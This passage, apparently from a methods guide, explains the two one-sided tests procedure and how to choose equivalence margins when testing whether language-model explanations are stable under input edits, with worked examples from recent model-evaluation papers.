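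This kind of truncation can easily produce unequal errors. If an edit makes explanations slightly longer, or moves a reason from the first sentence to the second, the limit will cut off more mentions in one version than in the other, and a better scorer will not recover them.

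## The two one-sided tests procedure

Once the explanations of both versions have been scored, the researcher has to decide whether the difference between their scores is negligible. The standard method is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST. Unlike in an ordinary significance test, the null hypothesis is that the effect is at least as large as the equivalence margin, so scarce or noisy data make it harder to claim that an explanation is stable.

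The researcher has to fix the margin, written *m* below, before seeing the data. Suppose for now that ten percentage points is the smallest shift in a citation rate that would matter. (How to justify such a figure is a separate problem.)

### The hypotheses and the decision rule

For a true effect Δ on the explanation, the hypotheses are

$$H_0: \Delta \le -m \ \text{ or } \ \Delta \ge m \qquad\qquad H_1: -m < \Delta < m$$

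The null hypothesis covers two separate ranges, large decreases and large increases, so the researcher tests each one. With $\hat\Delta$ for the observed difference and *SE* for its standard error, the test statistics are

$$z_L = \frac{\hat\Delta + m}{SE} \qquad\qquad z_U = \frac{\hat\Delta - m}{SE}$$

The first is the distance from the lower margin up to the estimate, counted in standard errors. The second is the distance from the upper margin, and it is negative when the estimate lies below that margin. At the 5% level, the researcher declares equivalence if *z*<sub>L</sub> is at least 1.645 and *z*<sub>U</sub> is at most −1.645. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time. (When the standard error comes from a small number of items, a somewhat larger value from the *t* distribution replaces 1.645.)

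Each test has a p-value, and the p-value of the procedure is the larger of the two. If the larger p-value is below 0.05, both are.

TOST does not need the stricter threshold that running two tests usually calls for because each test adds another chance of a false positive. A true effect cannot be both a large decrease and a large increase, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true. To declare equivalence falsely, the researcher must reject the true one, which happens at most 5% of the time, and also reject the other. Statisticians call this kind of procedure an intersection-union test, and *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) uses the concept to unify the theory of equivalence testing.

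### Why the interval is 90% and not 95%

Rearranging the two conditions gives

$$\hat\Delta - 1.645\,SE \ \ge\ -m \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat\Delta + 1.645\,SE \ \le\ m$$

The left-hand sides are the two ends of the ordinary 90% confidence interval. TOST at the 5% level therefore gives the same result as checking whether the whole interval lies within the margins.

A 90% interval still keeps the risk of falsely concluding equivalence to at most 5%. The interval misses the true value 10% of the time, 5% by lying entirely below it and 5% by lying entirely above it. If the true effect is an increase of ten points or more, only an interval that lies too low can lead to false equivalence, and if it is a decrease of that size, only an interval that lies too high can.

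Using a 95% interval is the same as running TOST at the 2.5% level. With an observed difference of 1 point and a standard error of 5, the 90% interval (−7.2 to +9.2) lies within ten points of zero, but the 95% interval (−8.8 to +10.8) does not. A researcher may prefer the stricter test, but should then describe it as a 2.5% test.

Berger and Hsu warn that this correspondence does not always hold. It holds here because the ordinary 90% interval misses the true effect 5% of the time on each side. An interval that missed 8% of the time on one side and 2% on the other would still have 90% coverage, but using it could lead to a false finding of equivalence 8% of the time. Berger and Hsu also describe ways to build 95% intervals that match a 5% equivalence test. One simple method is to extend the 90% interval to include zero whenever it lies entirely above or below zero. The extended interval can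 miss a true effect only by ending between zero and that effect, which happens 5% of the time.

### The method that TOST replaced

TOST comes from drug regulation. The maker of a generic drug has to show that it delivers about as much of the active ingredient into the blood as the original does, and for years many companies based this claim on a non-significant difference. Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, examined a more careful form of that argument, which he called the power approach, in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987). The power approach requires that the difference be non-significant at the 5% level and that the study have had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference as large as the margin.

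Schuirmann shows that the power approach can give absurd verdicts. In his example, the margin is 20 units and the standard error has 10 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to a trial with about 12 subjects. Suppose the observed difference is 10 units. If the standard error is 6, the difference is not significant and the estimated power is adequate, so a researcher using the power approach would conclude equivalence. If the standard error is 2, the same difference is significant, so the researcher could no longer conclude equivalence, even though the measurement is more precise. A researcher could easily apply the same reasoning to explanations by arguing that "we had 80% power to detect a ten-point shift and found nothing significant".

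TOST reverses both conclusions. With a standard error of 6, the 90% interval runs from about −0.9 to 20.9 and extends past the margin. With a standard error of 2, it runs from about 6.4 to 13.6, well inside the margin.

The power approach also fails to control the rate of false equivalence. Some of its users believed this rate was 5%, the level at which they tested for a difference, and others believed it was 20%, the complement of 80% power. Schuirmann calculated that the maximum rate is 6% with 10 degrees of freedom, 9.6% with 40 and 11.9% with 100. The maximum approaches 20% as the degrees of freedom increase. The approach is therefore especially unsuitable for studying language models, because a researcher with thousands of responses could face an error rate close to 20%.

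In very precise studies, the power approach has the opposite problem. Schuirmann considers a study in which the margin is eight times the standard error. If the true effect is 60% of the margin, which the researcher has defined as negligible, the power approach almost never declares equivalence, because the study nearly always detects the effect. TOST would declare equivalence more than 90% of the time. Schuirmann found intermediate cases where the power approach declares true equivalence more often than TOST at the 5% level, but only where the power approach falsely declares equivalence more than 5% of the time. When he allowed TOST a similar error rate, it was at least as likely to declare equivalence for every true effect within the margins.

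American and European regulators adopted TOST as the standard test for generic drugs. It has since spread to psychology and medicine, but the University of Oxford describes it as still underused in much of the life and natural sciences.

### TOST on the nurse data

Applied to the nurse experiment by Matton and colleagues, with a margin of ten points and 100 responses per version, TOST gives these results:

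| Share of explanations that cite... | Difference (points) | Standard error | *z*<sub>L</sub> | *z*<sub>U</sub> | TOST p-value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| traits or skills | −2 | 5.2 | 1.54 | −2.32 | 0.061 | −10.5 to +6.5 |
| age | +10 | 6.6 | 3.02 | 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.9 to +20.9 |
| gender | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

The citation of traits fails the equivalence test because *z*<sub>L</sub> is just short of 1.645. The data rule out an increase of ten points but not a decrease of ten. The same percentages from 150 responses per version would have passed. However, a researcher who keeps adding responses until the test passes will wrongly declare equivalence more than 5% of the time. Collecting a larger, fresh sample with its size fixed in advance avoids this.

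The citation of age clearly fails the equivalence test. The observed increase equals the upper margin of ten points, so *z*<sub>U</sub> is zero, and the data cannot distinguish a true increase just below that margin from one just above it.

The usual formula fails for the gender row. Both observed rates are zero, so the estimated standard error is also zero, and both test statistics require division by zero. Software that reports the interval anyway will print "0 to 0" whether there were five responses or five thousand, and that interval lies within any margin.

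An exact calculation avoids the standard error altogether. If the true citation rate after the swap were *r*, the probability of seeing no citation in 100 independent responses would be (1 − *r*)<sup>100</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.030$$

The data therefore rule out a rate of 3% or more after the swap, and the same bound holds for the original version. The rate can rise by *m* points only if it is at least *m* after the swap, and it can fall by *m* points only if it was at least *m* originally. The exact tests therefore reject every change of three points or more in either direction, and gender's citation rate passes at a margin of ten points with a p-value of about 0.00003. For other sample sizes *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*.

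A score test instead corrects the formula by computing the standard error from the rates that best fit the data, assuming the true difference equals the margin. For zero citations in both versions and a margin of ten points, those rates are 0% and 10%. The standard error is then √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100), or 3 points, and the two statistics are about 3.3 and −3.3. This method rules out changes of more than about 2.6 points, slightly below the exact bound. The ordinary formula is also unreliable near 0% and 100%, so a score-based or exact method is safer whenever either version has only a few explanations with a citation or only a few without.

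Gender passes the equivalence test, but this is little evidence that the explanations are stable, because gender was never among the stated reasons. The stated reasons did include traits and age, and neither factor passes.

### Four possible results

An ordinary test for a difference and an equivalence test can together give any of four combinations of results, which Lakens (2017) sets out for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*. All four can arise from citation rates in the nurse question. The examples below again use a margin of ten points, and two of them are hypothetical samples.

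| Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent? | Example | 90% interval | What the researcher may write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | gender, 0% in both versions, 100 responses each | −3 to +3 (exact) | "Any effect is smaller than ten points." |
| Yes | Yes | age, 62% to 63%, 20,000 responses each | +0.2 to +1.8 | "There is an effect, and it is smaller than ten points." |
| Yes | No | age, 62% to 72%, 200 responses each | +2.3 to +17.7 | "There is an effect, and we cannot rule out that it is ten points or more." |
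| No | No | age, 62% to 72%, 100 responses each | −0.9 to +20.9 | "The data are inconclusive." |

The phrase "no effect" appears nowhere in the last column, not even in the first row.

The one-point shift in the second row is both significant and negligible because the two tests compare it with different values. The *Introduction to Equivalence Testing with TOSTER*, by Lakens and Caldwell (2025), a guide to a statistical software package, describes how researchers compared the mathematics scores of boys and girls across seven million American students. They defined a difference as trivial if it was below 0.1 standard deviations. In the second grade the difference was 0.06, with a 90% interval from 0.055 to 0.065. This interval excludes zero and lies entirely below 0.1, so the difference was both significant and trivial by that definition.

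For selective dependence, this combination supports the claim that the uncited factor has a negligible effect. The report should still mention the significant difference, because a reader who would choose a smaller margin may disagree.

Some researchers test for a difference first and run an equivalence test only if the difference is non-significant, a practice called conditional equivalence testing. They can then never find that a difference is both statistically significant and negligible. They would record the one-point shift above as an effect without learning that it was negligible. *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* lists several problems with this practice and notes that in large samples both tests are often significant. Researchers should therefore run the equivalence test whatever the test for a difference shows.

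In the third combination, the effect is real but could lie on either side of the margin, so the result does not show that the uncited factor has a meaningful effect. That would require the whole interval to lie beyond the margin. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) describe a three-sided test that extends TOST to detect meaningful effects, and they report that this does not raise error rates or reduce power. The possible conclusions are a meaningful decrease, a negligible effect or a meaningful increase, though the result can also be inconclusive. The three-sided test suits uncited factors well because a researcher would want to report a meaningful dependence as clearly as a negligible one.

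The fourth combination is not evidence of an effect, even though the equivalence test failed. Schuirmann points out that failing to reject the null hypothesis of non-equivalence does not prove it, and a further study of the same products could still show that they are equivalent. Lakens and Caldwell apply TOST to an experiment Lakens had published on whether the colour of Chinese characters affects people's guesses about their meaning. Lakens had predicted no effect in five of the six conditions, each with about 20 participants. The results were equivalent in three of those five, within a wide margin of 0.68 standard deviations, and inconclusive in the other two. Lakens and Caldwell concede that the original conclusions should have been more tentative.

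### Graded scores, paired scores and repeated samples

TOST needs only an estimate and a standard error, so it works for any of the usual explanation scores. For a graded judgement, the standard error comes from the spread of the ratings. Lakens gives the example of a failed replication of a study in which people who had seen organic food made harsher moral judgements. According to the corrected figures in the software guide, 95 people in the control group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale and 89 people in the organic-food group averaged 5.22. With a margin of 0.429 points and a standard error of 0.132, the two test statistics are 3.48 and −3.03, so the groups were equivalent (p = 0.001). When the groups differ in size, Lakens recommends the Welch variant of the test, which does not assume equal spread.

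The right standard error depends on how the researcher collected the explanations. The nurse experiment used one item and drew each response from the model independently, so the formula for two independent samples is correct, but the conclusion applies only to that item. Most studies use many items so that their conclusions generalise, and their explanations come in matched sets.

The simplest matched design has one explanation per version of each item, for instance because the model always takes its most probable next word. Each item then gives a pair of yes/no scores. Suppose that in 200 items, 110 explanations cite a factor in both versions and 62 in neither. Another 17 gain the reason after the edit and 11 lose it. The citation rate rises from 60.5% to 63.5%, or by three points. Only the 28 items that changed contribute to the uncertainty. With *g* for the number of items that gain the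 reason, *l* for the number that lose it and *n* for the number of items,

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{g - l}{n} \qquad\qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{g + l - \frac{(g-l)^2}{n}}$$

The standard error is 2.6 points, and the 90% interval runs from −1.3 to +7.3, which is within ten points of zero. If the researcher had ignored the pairing, the standard error would have been 4.9 points and the interval would have reached +11.0, so the test would have failed to show equivalence.

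This formula has the same flaw as the unpaired one, because the standard error is zero if no item changes. Tango (1998) solved the problem for paired data with a score test. The statistic for the upper margin is

$$z_U = \frac{g - l - nm}{\sqrt{n\,\big[\,2\hat q + m(1-m)\,\big]}}$$

where *q̂* is the best estimate of the share of items that lose the reason, on the assumption that the true difference equals *m*. It is the larger root of the quadratic equation

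$$2n\,q^2 + \big[(2n - g + l)\,m - g - l\big]\,q - l\,m(1-m) = 0$$

For the lower margin, the researcher replaces *m* with −*m* in both formulas. In the example, the statistics are 4.3 and −2.4, so the test passes with a p-value of about 0.007, slightly more conservative than the 0.004 from the simpler formula. If no item had changed, the test would still give a finite result that depends on the number of items.

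When the researcher samples many explanations of each version, the items have to remain the unit of analysis. For each item, one subtracts the citation rate in the original from the rate in the changed version. The estimate is the average of these differences, and its standard error is

$$SE = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{K}}$$

where *s*<sub>d</sub> is the standard deviation of the differences and *K* is the number of items. The 30 social-bias questions that Matton and colleagues used, with 50 responses to each version, would yield 30 differences for a given edit and not 1,500.

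Pooling all the responses can produce false equivalence. Suppose a study has 40 items and samples 25 explanations of each version, so that there are 1,000 explanations per version, and the citation rate rises from 60% to 65%. If the researcher treats all the responses as independent, the 90% interval runs from 1.4 to 8.6 points and passes. But suppose the effect varies between items, and the 40 differences have a standard deviation of 22 points. The standard error is then 3.5 points, the interval runs from −0.9 to +10.9, and the test fails. The pooled interval ignores the fact that another 40 items might have reacted differently, so it describes at most these particular items. (Averaging differences with opposite signs raises a further problem, because they can cancel out.)

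The bootstrap is an alternative that needs no formula for the standard error. The researcher draws 40 items at random from the 40, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn item keeps all its explanations of both versions. The researcher recomputes the average effect, repeats the procedure several thousand times and takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results as the 90% interval. The bootstrap is useful for scores with awkward distributions, such as text similarity, and for estimates that involve several steps, such as citation rates corrected for the scorer's errors. For corrected citation rates, each repetition should also resample the labelled explanations used to estimate those errors. If several items come from one template, the researcher should draw whole templates instead of individual items.

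The bootstrap has two weaknesses that can make a finding of equivalence too likely. Its intervals are too narrow when there are few items, by about 15% with ten items and roughly normal data. And if every item shows a difference of exactly zero, every resample does too, so the interval is again "0 to 0".

### The smallest margin the data support

A verdict at one margin is of limited use to a reader who would have chosen another. The researcher can therefore turn the test around and report the smallest margin at which it would have passed:

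$$m^* = |\hat\Delta| + 1.645\,SE$$

The smallest margin at which the test would pass is whichever end of the 90% interval lies further from zero. In the nurse experiment, it is 10.5 points for traits and 20.9 for age. For gender, the exact method gives 3.0. A reader who considers 15 points negligible can see that traits would pass and age would not. In the study of models' reports about their own computations, Ferrara gets an upper bound on an effect by inverting a test in this way.

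The smallest margin is a valid 95% upper bound on the size of the effect. A positive true effect exceeds this bound only when the upper end of the interval falls below the true effect, which happens 5% of the time. The same reasoning applies to negative effects. The researcher can therefore write that the data rule out effects larger than 10.5 points on the citation of traits.

The researcher may not compute this number first and then announce that the explanations are equivalent "within a margin of 11 points", because every dataset passes at some margin. The age data pass at 21 points, and a batch of ten responses per version would pass at an even larger margin. The calculation shows how large the effect could be, but the researcher has to judge on other grounds whether an effect of that size matters.

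### The objection that TOST is biased

*An Unbiased Test for the Bioequivalence Problem* (Brown, Hwang and Munk, 1997) points out that TOST is biased, meaning that it is sometimes less likely to reject the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false than when it is true. Even if the true effect is zero, the probability that TOST declares equivalence falls towards zero as the standard error grows.

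Under the formula for the smallest margin, no observed difference can pass, not even zero, if 1.645 standard errors exceed *m*. With a margin of ten points, the standard error can be at most about 6.1 points. The standard error for the citation of age was 6.6 points, so at those citation rates, 100 responses per version were too few for any result to pass.

Brown and colleagues constructed an unbiased test with the same 5% limit on false equivalence. Every result that counts as equivalent under TOST also counts as equivalent under this test, as do some others, so it always has more power. For example, with 19 degrees of freedom and a standard error of 0.55 times the margin, its power at a true effect of zero is almost double that of TOST.

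The additional cases are a problem because they are all noisy. However large the observed difference, the new test declares equivalence if the standard error is large enough. The researcher may then have to reject the hypothesis that the effect exceeds 10 points while estimating it at 12, which Brown and colleagues themselves call embarrassing. They suggest trimmed versions of the test that avoid this but introduce some bias or lose some power.

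Schuirmann had already raised this objection to a similar earlier test by Hauck and Anderson. Its p-value is the difference between the p-values of the two one-sided tests. If these are 0.44 and 0.40, the data cannot rule out either a large decrease or a large increase, and TOST gives a p-value of 0.44. Hauck and Anderson's test gives 0.04, which is significant. For a ten-point margin, one-sided p-values like these would require a standard error of about 50 points, roughly what two responses per version would give. Schuirmann held that an inadequate study should have no chance of demonstrating equivalence.

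Brown and colleagues looked for a fundamental argument against declaring equivalence from very noisy data and found none. They cite a proof that any test that never does so must lose all its power as the noise increases. They are right about the mathematics, but when the standard error is enormous, their test declares equivalence in about 5% of repetitions whatever the true effect is. A result that is about as likely when the effect is large as when it is zero provides almost no evidence either way, so TOST seems to lose little by never declaring equivalence from such data.

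The practical case for the improved test is also weak in a well-planned study. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the gain is negligible when the standard error is below 0.4 times the margin, or when the maximum power is above 80%. That probably explains much of why their test has not replaced TOST, which anyone can carry out by looking at a confidence interval. Wellek and Blettner, however, recommend tests optimised for power in *Establishing equivalence or non-inferiority in clinical trials*, to keep the number of subjects as low as possible. Their argument is strong for clinical trials, where each additional subject is a patient. For a test of explanations, the extra observations are more responses or more items, and collecting them is usually easier than defending a conclusion of equivalence that depends on noise.

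## Choosing the equivalence margin

Suppose changing an applicant's first name raises the share of explanations citing her experience by 3 percentage points, with a standard error of 4. The 90% interval runs from −3.6 to +9.6. A researcher with a margin of 10 points would conclude that the name has a negligible effect, while one with a margin of 5 would call the same data inconclusive. They disagree about how large an effect must be to matter, and they can't settle that by analyzing the explanations further.

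The margin defines what "no effect" means in an equivalence test, so the strength of the conclusion depends on how well the margin is justified. With a margin of 40 percentage points and enough data, a model could pass even if it cited experience in 80% of its explanations for one name and 45% for another.

### Grounds for a margin

The best basis for choosing the margin is the harm that a change in the explanation would do to someone who relies on it. Suppose a lender sends 10,000 rejection letters a year, each with reasons written by a model. An applicant who reads that her income was too low may spend a year trying to raise it. If changing applicants' first names shifted the rate at which the model cites income by five percentage points, 500 more or fewer letters would give that reason. The lender might decide that it can accept a change of at most 200 letters, which makes the margin two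 percentage points.

Other people can check and dispute the premises of a margin of this kind. But someone has to supply the numbers, and they depend on what the explanation is used for. Somebody reading why a website recommended a film has much less at stake than the loan applicant. Experiments could show how large a shift has to be before readers notice that the reasons have changed, but a shift can do harm without anyone noticing it, since no applicant could detect a five-point shift from her own letter.

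Another option is to set the margin at a fraction of the cited factor's effect. This fits selective dependence well, because the claim is that the stated reason depends on one factor and not on others. Similarly, medical researchers comparing a new drug with an established one set the margin at a fraction of the established drug's advantage over a placebo. Eftekharizadeh also uses a scale based on the natural effect of a cue. A fraction also works for scores without a meaningful unit, such as log-probabilities or ratings out of ten. If the scorer's error rates are the same for every version of the input, scoring errors shrink the effects of cited and uncited factors in the same proportion, so the fraction needs no correction for them, whereas a margin in points does.

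The researcher still has to choose the fraction, and the margin also depends on how much they change the cited factor. Cutting ten years of experience to one will usually affect explanations more than cutting it to seven, so the larger cut makes the test of the uncited factor easier to pass. A strong cited effect can also make the margin too wide. If the cited factor moves the citation rate by 90 points, 20% of that is 18 points, or 1,800 letters, which the lender would be unlikely to consider negligible.

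A margin based on placebo edits, which reword the input without altering any factor, would be most lenient for the least stable models. If rephrasing a question shifts a model's reasons by 15 points, the margin would be 15 points. Such a margin may seem more objective, and it would be odd to demand that a new name affect explanations less than a synonym does, but measuring how unstable the explanations are doesn't establish how much instability is acceptable.

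Sampling noise is an even worse basis for the margin. A margin of two standard errors widens as the sample shrinks, which rewards researchers for collecting less data.

The remaining option is to use a conventional margin. Regulators of generic drugs, for example, usually require the ratio of the two products' average absorption to lie between 80% and 125%. A fixed convention makes studies comparable and prevents researchers from tailoring the margin to their results. But the drug convention reflects a medical judgement about what differences in absorption patients can tolerate, and researchers have no comparable experience with citation rates.

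A margin of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists often treat as a small effect, is not much help because its size in percentage points depends on the citation rate. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no score is √(*c*(1 − *c*)), where *c* is the citation rate. At a citation rate of 50%, the standard deviation is 50 points and the margin is 10. At 2%, they are 14 and 2.8. For graded ratings, an inconsistent rater increases the standard deviation, which widens the margin.

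When the explanations have a known use, the researcher should base the margin on harm and can add a relative margin as a second requirement. Requiring both does not raise the risk of false equivalence, because the researcher concludes equivalence only if every test passes. TOST needs no correction for its two tests for the same reason. Studies with no particular user in mind can fall back on a conventional figure.

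### Testing against a relative margin

Let Δ<sub>c</sub> be the effect of changing the cited factor and Δ<sub>u</sub> the effect of changing the uncited one, both on the same score. If changing the cited factor lowers the score, the researcher reverses the sign of both effects so that Δ<sub>c</sub> is positive. With *f* for the chosen fraction, the claim to be established is

$$-f\,\Delta_c < \Delta_u < f\,\Delta_c$$

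Suppose that changing an applicant's years of experience moves the citation of experience by 60 points, with a standard error of 5, and changing her name moves it by 3 points, with a standard error of 4. If the margin is set at 20% of the cited factor's effect, it is estimated at 12 points. An ordinary TOST with a margin of 12 points would ignore the uncertainty in that estimate, because it treats the margin as a known number.

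The solution is to test the two combinations Δ<sub>u</sub> − *f*Δ<sub>c</sub> and Δ<sub>u</sub> + *f*Δ<sub>c</sub> against zero. If the two estimates are independent, the statistics are

$$z_U = \frac{\hat\Delta_u - f\hat\Delta_c}{\sqrt{SE_u^2 + f^2 SE_c^2}} = \frac{3 - 12}{\sqrt{16 + 1}} \approx -2.2$$

$$z_L = \frac{\hat\Delta_u + f\hat\Delta_c}{\sqrt{SE_u^2 + f^2 SE_c^2}} = \frac{3 + 12}{\sqrt{16 + 1}} \approx 3.6$$

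Both test statistics lie beyond the usual threshold of 1.645, so the name's effect is equivalent to zero within 20% of the effect of experience (p ≈ 0.015). The uncertainty in the cited effect contributes little here because it is multiplied by *f*². If *f* were 0.5, it would contribute more than six times as much. The smallest fraction at which these data would pass the test is about 16%.

In practice, the two estimates are rarely independent, because researchers usually compare both changed versions with the same original explanations. If the original batch happens to cite experience unusually rarely, both differences come out too high. The variances then need a covariance term:

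$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta_u \mp f\hat\Delta_c) = SE_u^2 + f^2 SE_c^2 \mp 2f\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\Delta_u, \hat\Delta_c)$$

With three independent batches of responses, the covariance equals the variance of the original citation rate. Suppose that variance is 8, half the variance of the name's effect. Including the covariance then lowers the standard error from 4.1 to 3.7 for the upper test and raises it to 4.5 for the lower one, so the test statistics become −2.4 and 3.3. The conclusion is the same here, but if the name had lowered the rate by 5 points, the lower test would have passed without the covariance term (1.70) and failed with it (1.56).

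If a study has many items, the researcher can avoid the formula by calculating both combinations for each item. The researcher then averages each combination across items and estimates its standard error from its spread. These standard errors already include any covariance.

The relative test correctly fails when the cited factor has only a weak effect. With the standard errors above and independent estimates, the test cannot pass unless the observed effect of experience is at least 34 points, even if the name has no observed effect. If a model's explanations barely respond to a change in experience, we have not shown that they depend on experience, so half of the claim of selective dependence is unsupported. A weak effect of the cited factor may also mean that the positive control has failed, which a test with a fixed ten-point margin would not reveal.

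A very large study could still pass the relative test with a cited effect of five points and an uncited effect of a fraction of a point. The researcher should therefore also set a minimum size for the cited effect.

### Points, ratios and odds

A margin of a fixed number of percentage points is a larger relative change when the citation rate is low than when it is high. The table shows the range of rates that would count as equivalent to the original rate under each kind of margin.

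| Original citation rate | Within 10 points | Within a ratio of 1.25 | Within an odds ratio of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% to 12% | 1.6% to 2.5% | 1.3% to 3.0% |
| 50% | 40% to 60% | 40% to 62.5% | 40% to 60% |
| 90% | 80% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 86% to 93% |

The three margins are nearly the same when the citation rate is 50%, but when it is 2%, a ten-point margin allows the rate to rise sixfold, to 12%, or fall to zero.

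Suppose a model cites "poor cultural fit" as a reason for rejection in 8 of 400 explanations with one name and in 32 of 400 with another. Applicants with the second name receive this reason four times as often, but the equivalence test still passes at a margin of ten percentage points. This is because the difference is six points, with a 90% interval from about 3.5 to 8.5.

To test a ratio, the researcher takes its logarithm, which makes doubling and halving equally large, and uses the standard error

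$$SE_{\log} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{n\,c} + \frac{1-c'}{n\,c'}}$$

TOST then proceeds as before, with margins of ±log *r*, where *r* is the largest acceptable ratio. In the example, the 90% interval for the ratio is about 2.1 to 7.6, which lies entirely outside the margins for *r* = 1.25 and even *r* = 2.

Ratios also have drawbacks. They are undefined if the original rate is zero, as it was for gender in the nurse experiment, and they are hard to estimate for rare reasons. To show that a rate of 2% has neither doubled nor halved, a researcher needs at least 552 responses per version even if the two observed rates are identical, compared with about a dozen at a rate of 50%. When explanations nearly always cite a reason, the ratio of citation rates can stay close to 1 despite a large relative change in how often they omit it. If the citation rate falls from 98% to 96%, the ratio is 0.98, although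 twice as many explanations now omit the reason. The odds ratio, which compares *c*/(1 − *c*) between versions, treats citing and omitting a reason symmetrically, but few people find odds easy to interpret.

For common reasons, a margin in percentage points is usually better because it shows how many explanations have changed. For a rare but serious reason, such as poor cultural fit in hiring, a ratio is better. When a study covers both, a ratio also keeps a single margin from being strict for common reasons and lenient for rare ones.

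### Margins in recent language-model research

Several papers from 2026 use equivalence tests to compare language models. Their margins are for accuracy, prediction error or behaviour, not explanations, so the figures do not apply here, but the reasons given for choosing them are still instructive.

*NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares models' accuracy on logic puzzles in English and Korean, using a margin of ten points set in advance. The researchers had adjusted the puzzles until a reference model solved about 75% of the easy ones, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones, allowing ten points either way, and the margin matches that allowance. On the eight types of puzzle that differed only in language, the gaps ranged from 2.7 points in favour of Korean to 5.0 in favour of English, and all 12 models in the analysis passed.

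This margin supports the conclusion that switching languages matters less than how precisely the benchmark defines difficulty. It does not show that a smaller gap would be harmless to Korean users. The published accuracies imply that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the largest gap, would have failed at any margin below about 7.4 points.

The same ten-point margin also applied to models with very different accuracies. GPT-5.5 solved 83% of the English puzzles and Solar-100B solved 15%, so Solar-100B's accuracy could have fallen by two thirds in Korean and still been within the margin. Choi and colleagues sensibly excluded models with an overall accuracy below 3%. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, solved 2.3% of the puzzles in English and 1.2% in Korean, and this drop of nearly half would have counted as equivalence under a ten-point margin.

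Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*, chose a margin of five points in advance and justified it only as a "strict operating tolerance". They built a system that converts written rules for call centres into executable workflows, and used a language model to judge whether each of 635 workflows was valid. GPT-5.3-chat using the new system matched GPT-5.2 using an ordinary prompt; the difference was 0.8 points, with a 90% interval from −2.0 to +3.6. The best result for GPT-4.1 was 8.4 points below GPT-5.2 and failed the equivalence test.

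As Iyer and colleagues argue, the failed comparison is good evidence that their test does not find everything equivalent, and a study of explanations should include a similar contrast. But it does not justify a margin of five points in particular, because any whole number from 4 to 11 would have given the same two results. With a margin of seven points or more, GPT-5.3-chat would also have counted as equivalent to Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model that it failed to match at five. A better argument would have been that five points is about a fifth of the 24-point improvement that the new system gave GPT-5.3-chat.

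One useful check on a margin is whether it would accept a treatment that does nothing. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) compared five routing designs, which determine which of a model's many small subnetworks process each piece of text. The margin was 0.03 in loss, a measure of prediction error, or about one point of perplexity, a related measure. All ten pairs of designs passed. The largest difference was 0.023, so at least one pair would have failed at a margin of 0.02.

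Ternovtsii and Bilak justify the margin of 0.03 by comparing it with the difference between two training runs of the same design (0.013) and with the lead of a standard router that clearly outperformed all five designs (0.033). Both figures come from the same series of experiments as the comparisons, so they support the margin less well than if it had been fixed beforehand. The margin also does poorly on the check, because a router with random, untrained assignments reached a perplexity of 35.03 in a single run, only 0.41 worse than one of the trained designs. Ternovtsii and Bilak also compared three of the designs on ordinary accuracy benchmarks with a margin of two percentage points, and only one of nine comparisons passed. Equivalence on one outcome therefore did not extend to another, although these small models scored close to chance on the benchmarks.

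The margin in *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) was also too wide for one model. The study altered models' internal states to make unsafe tool calls more or less frequent, and compared two methods of computing the alteration. All five comparisons met an equivalence margin of seven percentage points. For Ministral-3-8B, however, the alterations changed the rate of unsafe calls by only 5.6 to 6.9 points, so an alteration with no effect would have differed from them by less than the margin. For Qwen3.5-9B, the alterations raised the rate by more than 76 points, so seven points was a demanding standard. A margin set at 20% of the effect would have been about 15 points for Qwen and just over one point for Ministral.

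### Margins chosen after the data

A reviewer suggested the seven-point margin after Bonás and colleagues had seen their main results. They label the analysis exploratory and state that nobody had independently established seven points as negligible. They are right to report it this way, because a researcher who knows the results can always find a margin that gives the desired verdict. The interval for the applicant's name ran from −3.6 to +9.6, so a margin of ten points would show equivalence while a margin of five would not, and a researcher could find equally good reasons for either.

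Registration, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting responses, prevents the researcher from choosing the margin after seeing the results. The plan should state the margin and the reason for it, whether it is measured in points or as a ratio, and which edits and score the researcher will use. If the margin depends on a placebo effect or on harm to readers, the researcher can estimate these in a pilot study, then fix the margin before collecting fresh responses. Researchers can easily run the whole experiment on a language model privately before registering it, so registration is most convincing when the items are also new.

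Keeping to a registered margin can mean reporting inconclusive results. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* describes three registered comparisons between ways of obtaining a model's confidence in its answers. The outcome was the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, and the margin was 0.015. With 198 questions, all three comparisons were inconclusive, and the paper reports them as such. It also comes with a log of deviations from the plan. If the margin had not been registered, widening it afterwards could have turned some of these results into findings of equivalence.

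But registering a margin in advance does not make it reasonable. The call-centre study fixed its margin at five points beforehand but gave no reason why a difference of that size in valid workflows would not matter.

Reporting the verdict at several margins shows how much the conclusion depends on the margin. For the applicant's name, a table might list "inconclusive" at two and five points and "equivalent" at ten and fifteen. This needs no correction for multiple tests as long as "equivalent" means only that the effect is smaller than the stated margin, because an effect smaller than ten points is also smaller than fifteen. It is misleading, however, if the researcher picks the most convenient margin from the table and calls an effect below it negligible.

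Inverting TOST gives the smallest supported margin, which summarizes the whole table in one number. Iyer and colleagues report it for each comparison: 4 points for GPT-5.3-chat against GPT-5.2, 7 against Opus 4.6, and 12 for GPT-4.1 against GPT-5.2.

Readers must still decide what size of effect would matter before they can draw a conclusion from this number. For the applicant's name, the smallest supported margin is 9.6 points. The lender, which can accept a change of at most two points, would conclude that the evidence is insufficient, but a film website might be satisfied.

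## How many items and samples are needed

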